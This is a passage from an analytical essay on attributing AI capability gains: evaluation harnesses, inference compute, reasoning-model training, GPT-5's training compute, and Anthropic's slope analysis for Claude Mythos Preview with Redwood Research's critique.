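| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. At equal settings, switching harnesses changed the score by 36 to 81 points. Effort affected scores a lot in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the other, partly because scores there were already close to 100%. The effort setting is a poor measure of total inference compute. In the Standard harness, the run with no reasoning effort cost $49,791, nearly twice as much as the run with maximum effort.

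OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI sells access to these features and recommends them to customers, but ARC Prize's results with Astra support the finding. Neither organisation gives separate scores for retained reasoning and compaction, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

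Gains from a harness can easily be mistaken for gains from training. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026), the most widely shared comparison was between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's came from a different one. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, so 55 of the 92 points remain when only the model changes. Changing the model therefore made a large difference, but the scores don't show which part of Astra's training was responsible.

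Better note-taking is one possible explanation. ARC Prize observed that Astra invented a compact notation for objects, rules and plans, and that its notes were more precise and denser than those of other models. Researchers could test this without access to the weights by swapping Astra's and Sol's notes partway through a game. If Sol then played much better, its earlier failures would have come partly from what it recorded.

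### What more inference compute buys

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, compared model generations under equal test conditions. The main experiment covered three successive models from Anthropic (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. Every model used the same simple harness, with compaction, and had five attempts at each task under each of two conditions. In one, the model was told whether each submitted answer was correct. In the other, it was told only that the answer had been saved. It could keep submitting answers until it succeeded, ran out of tokens or began to repeat itself.

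The researchers allowed far more tokens than most published tests do. The table shows how much the average score rose between the usual limit and theirs.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench, computer tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
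| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench, medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software tests were small partly because the token limit less than doubled. On HealthBench, however, a limit more than 600 times higher barely helped, so the models seem to have had little use for the extra tokens in this harness.

McFadyen and colleagues then asked what had improved between generations, using these five benchmarks and a set of 71 cybersecurity tasks that covered a partly different group of models. They separated three kinds of improvement:

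- *Reach* is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate attempts.
- *Reliability* is how often it solves the tasks within its reach.
- *Efficiency* is how few output tokens it needs to solve them.

Reach improved on all six benchmarks and reliability on five. Efficiency improved on four, but less consistently, so the researchers credit the gains mainly to reach and reliability. Newer models had the same token limits as older ones, so a larger allowance can't explain their lead. However, newer models often made better use of a large allowance. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores levelled off early as token use increased, while later models' scores generally kept rising, so a test with a low limit would have missed some of the progress.

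Reach and reliability overlap. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has about an 8% chance of succeeding at least twice in five attempts. If a newer model solves it 50% of the time, that chance is 81%, so the task will probably count as newly reached even though the older model could already solve it occasionally. The study therefore doesn't settle whether newer models acquired abilities or became better at using old ones. Pass@k raises the same problem for reinforcement learning. The FrontierMath results also rest on only 12 tasks, and newer models may have seen some of them in training.

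The rules for submitting answers also affect scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing repeated submissions raised the share of questions solved by 25.2 percentage points when the model learned whether each answer was correct, but by only 9.3 points when it didn't. Such feedback is realistic for software, where a program can run the tests, but less so for open-ended expert questions. McFadyen and colleagues recommend stating the submission rules, reporting scores over a range of token budgets, and comparing model generations at equal budgets.

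### How much of the reasoning gain comes from longer answers?

Reinforcement learning makes reasoning models better at working through problems, but the models also write much longer chains of reasoning when tested, which makes each use more expensive. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Toby Ord (2025) tried to divide the gain between the training and the longer reasoning.

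Ord compared Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was the model it had started from. Sonnet 3.7's score rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens it used. Ord extended this line down to the length of the older model's answers. The gap between the line and the older model's score is the gain from reinforcement learning at equal answer length, and the rise along the line is the gain from longer answers.

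| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord reworked an earlier analysis by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), which estimated that early reasoning models had a compute-equivalent gain of about 10. By Ord's account, Ho and Berg credited about half of the improvement to training because Sonnet 3.7 did better than the older model even with extended thinking switched off. But its answers were still about twice as long as the older model's, so some of that half came from length, which Ord's method corrects for.

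The division is useful for estimating costs but less informative about causes, because the older model may not have been able to use longer answers. The missing measurement on MATH is the older model's score with answers as long as Sonnet 3.7's. If length alone would have added 28 points, the two effects add up and reinforcement learning accounts for 18% of the gain. If length alone would have added nothing, reinforcement learning's share under Shapley averaging is 59%, and the whole 34-point gain would disappear without it. Ord recognises that the training teaches the model to use long chains of reasoning productively. His figures also come from one pair of models, and he points out that public comparisons between later generations would include the effects of every other improvement in training.

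Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, accepts that gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer outputs, but doubts that the added cost will last. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2 has a higher price per token, so the cost fell about threefold over those eight months. The paper roughly estimates that costs generally fall 5- to 10-fold each year, though distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in real work.

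The reply also questions Ord's related claim that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. Ord based this mainly on two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. In one, 100 times more inference compute raised the score on a mathematics exam from about 20% to 80%. In the other, 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, and better training algorithms could make the second line steeper, so I would put little weight on the 10,000-fold figure for current models.

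Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises a different objection. Models now take on larger tasks, which need more tokens for the same reason that they take people longer. Suppose a model spends $10 on a task that would cost $100 in human labour, and its successor spends $80 on one that would cost $800. The cost per task has risen eightfold, but the model is still ten times cheaper than a person. Redwood suspects that much of the progress in 2025 was of this kind, though the post's illustration uses invented data. The objection applies less to Ord's three tests, where the questions stayed the same and the answers grew longer. Researchers could check it on larger tasks by comparing how fast inference costs and task lengths have grown.

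### What GPT-5 says about larger training runs

OpenAI hasn't published the training compute for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, but Epoch AI judges in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 very likely used less. GPT-5 still beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search, which is good evidence that a better model doesn't require a larger final training run.

Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training had become a much cheaper way to improve a model. Until about 2024, most language models used around 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Suppose a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. Tripling pre-training would cost another $400 million, and tripling post-training another $4 million. Epoch AI argues that with the new reasoning techniques, tripling post-training improved a model at least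 as much as tripling pre-training. It estimates very roughly that these techniques gave the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute.

This doesn't isolate post-training as the cause of GPT-5's lead. OpenAI may also have improved the pre-training data or the architecture, and GPT-5 could use more inference compute on each answer. Some of its training data may also have come from a larger model, whose compute would not be counted. Epoch AI's explanation for why OpenAI chose a smaller model, which includes pressure from competitors and a lack of time for experiments, is also an inference from outside the company.

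GPT-5 also doesn't show that compute matters less overall. Epoch AI thinks the total compute used to develop it, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Post-training can also be scaled up with little compute only temporarily. Once it takes up a large share of the compute budget, tripling it takes nearly as much compute as tripling everything. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

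The timing of progress across the industry only weakly supports the post-training explanation. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that scores on its capability index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, which "roughly coincides" with the rise of reasoning models. But Epoch AI dates the new reasoning techniques to around September 2024, several months after the estimated change. The estimated date may be imprecise, or something else may have started the acceleration.

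### The bend at Claude Mythos Preview

Developers know what they changed, so they could attribute capability gains much better than outsiders can. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) contains a rare detailed example. Anthropic wanted to know whether AI assistance had begun to compress two years of progress into one, so it first checked whether progress had sped up.

It adapted Epoch AI's capability index by adding many internal benchmarks, and called the result the Anthropic ECI, or AECI. The calculation works as follows:

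1. A statistical model places about 300 AI models and hundreds of benchmarks on one scale, so that a model's score can be estimated from whichever benchmarks it has taken.
2. Anthropic keeps the best setting of each of its own models, and only those models that set a new record.
3. It chooses one earlier model as a breakpoint and fits a straight line to the scores on each side.
4. The *slope ratio* is the yearly rise after the breakpoint divided by the yearly rise before it.

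Anthropic repeated this with each of the three preceding models as the breakpoint, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. It was lowest with the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, where the rise went from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, and highest at Opus 4.6, where it went from 15.7 to 67.4.

The highest ratio depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced only two months after Opus 4.6. Over such a short period, the release date affects the calculated rate as much as the score does. A rise of 8 points in two months is 48 points a year, but the same rise in four months would be 24. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and Anthropic says that a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could strengthen or weaken the result. It also found that the ratio stayed fairly stable when it removed families of benchmarks or groups of models. There is fairly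 good evidence that Mythos Preview was above the earlier trend, but poor evidence for any particular new rate of progress.

Anthropic acknowledges that the slope can't explain itself. It gives four reasons for concluding that AI assistance had not doubled the pace of progress:

- Interviews with the people involved indicated that the gains Anthropic could identify came from human research, without significant help from the models available at the time.
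- The bend reflects work done before Mythos Preview existed, so it says nothing about how much Mythos Preview will speed up later work.
- Technical staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimates that this less than doubles overall progress, because research also needs compute.
- Several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution shrank when Anthropic followed them up.

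The interviews are the most direct evidence, but Anthropic says they are also the evidence it can least substantiate publicly, because the research details are sensitive. External reviewers received additional details. The interviews can establish who had an idea and whether a model helped, but not how much the idea raised the AECI score, which would take an ablation. They also don't cover any part of the gain that Anthropic couldn't identify.

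### Criticism of the explanation

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) objects that the card doesn't say what "productivity" meant in the survey or how seriously Anthropic took the answers. Working four times as fast at everything is a much bigger change than doing one's current tasks four times as fast, because people give AI some tasks they would otherwise skip. Anthropic's system card for its next model described the survey as an informal, opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses.

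Redwood also doubts the step from productivity to progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the reported uplift, or about a 40-fold increase in productivity. Redwood's rough model is

speed of AI research = (speed-up in labour)^0.55 × (increase in compute for experiments)^0.45

overall progress = 2/3 × speed of AI research + 1/3

The final third represents progress from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. If staff really worked four times as fast with the same compute, overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the rate of progress would require them to work only 5.3 times as fast. But Redwood is unsure of the exponents and considers a labour exponent anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Over that range, a fourfold speed-up makes progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast, so the same survey answer could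 fall on either side of Anthropic's threshold.

Redwood's own low-confidence guess is that staff worked about 1.55 times as fast, not four times, which the formula converts into progress about 1.2 times as fast. It therefore agrees with Anthropic that AI assistance had not doubled progress, but finds the published argument inadequate. It also objects to the claim that the bend reflects earlier developments, because if weaker models had already sped up progress, a stronger one should be expected to speed it up more.

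Model size is an obvious alternative explanation to both human ideas and AI assistance. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview and conceded that Opus 4.7 was the weaker model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports. Anthropic calculated that Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 AECI point above the trend line through its earlier models, within the usual error. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months of extra progress at the old rate of 13.6 points a year.

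The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026), concluded that Mythos Preview was above the trend because of its extra size. If so, the bend may have been a one-time jump from moving to a larger kind of model, and progress could then return to the old rate. This is plausible, but Anthropic published neither model's size, and the two may have differed in other ways. Opus 4.7 might also have learned from Mythos Preview's outputs, and if it did, its results would not be independent evidence that the old trend had continued.

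Opus 4.7 also can't show whether Mythos Preview sped up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had used an early version internally only since 24 February, which left less than two months for any help to reach a released model. Opus 4.7 is also excluded from the slope calculation because it didn't set a new record. The same is true of Opus 4.8, which according to Anthropic (2026) didn't advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. In September 2026, with more time for an effect to appear, Anthropic reported finding no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI, consistent with its conclusion in April. A smaller acceleration could still have occurred.

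### What outsiders would need to see

Outsiders could check some of these claims if developers released information they already have. For the slope ratio, Anthropic could publish each model's score on each public benchmark, along with the dates it used, so that others can refit the lines. It could withhold the internal benchmarks and report how much the ratio changes without them. Redwood asks for the exact wording of the productivity survey, the model that converts productivity into progress, and ideally interviews by a third party.

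For reasoning models, developers could report scores from just before and just after reinforcement learning, at several equal token budgets. Nobody would then have to guess which base model Ord should have used. Developers would also have to make the earlier version write longer answers, to measure how much length improves scores without the training. They could also report the compute used for pre-training, post-training, experiments and any larger model that supplied training data, which would show what GPT-5's smaller training run left out.

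The most informative evidence about Mythos Preview would come from training models with the old and new recipes at two sizes. If the new recipe helped equally at both sizes, the human research that Anthropic credits would be a good explanation for the bend. If the old recipe did nearly as well at the larger size, scale would be the better explanation. A full-sized run would be very expensive, but developers routinely test ideas on smaller models. They could publish those results as compute-equivalent gains without describing the ideas. Such tests could still miss a gain that appears only at full scale, as the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM suggests.

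None of these runs would show whether AI systems helped researchers find the new recipe. To measure that, a company could randomly assign similar research projects to teams with and without its newest model, and record how much time and compute each project takes. The result would apply to individual projects, not the company's overall rate of progress, but it would replace the least certain number in the present argument, which is the staff's own estimate of how much faster they work.
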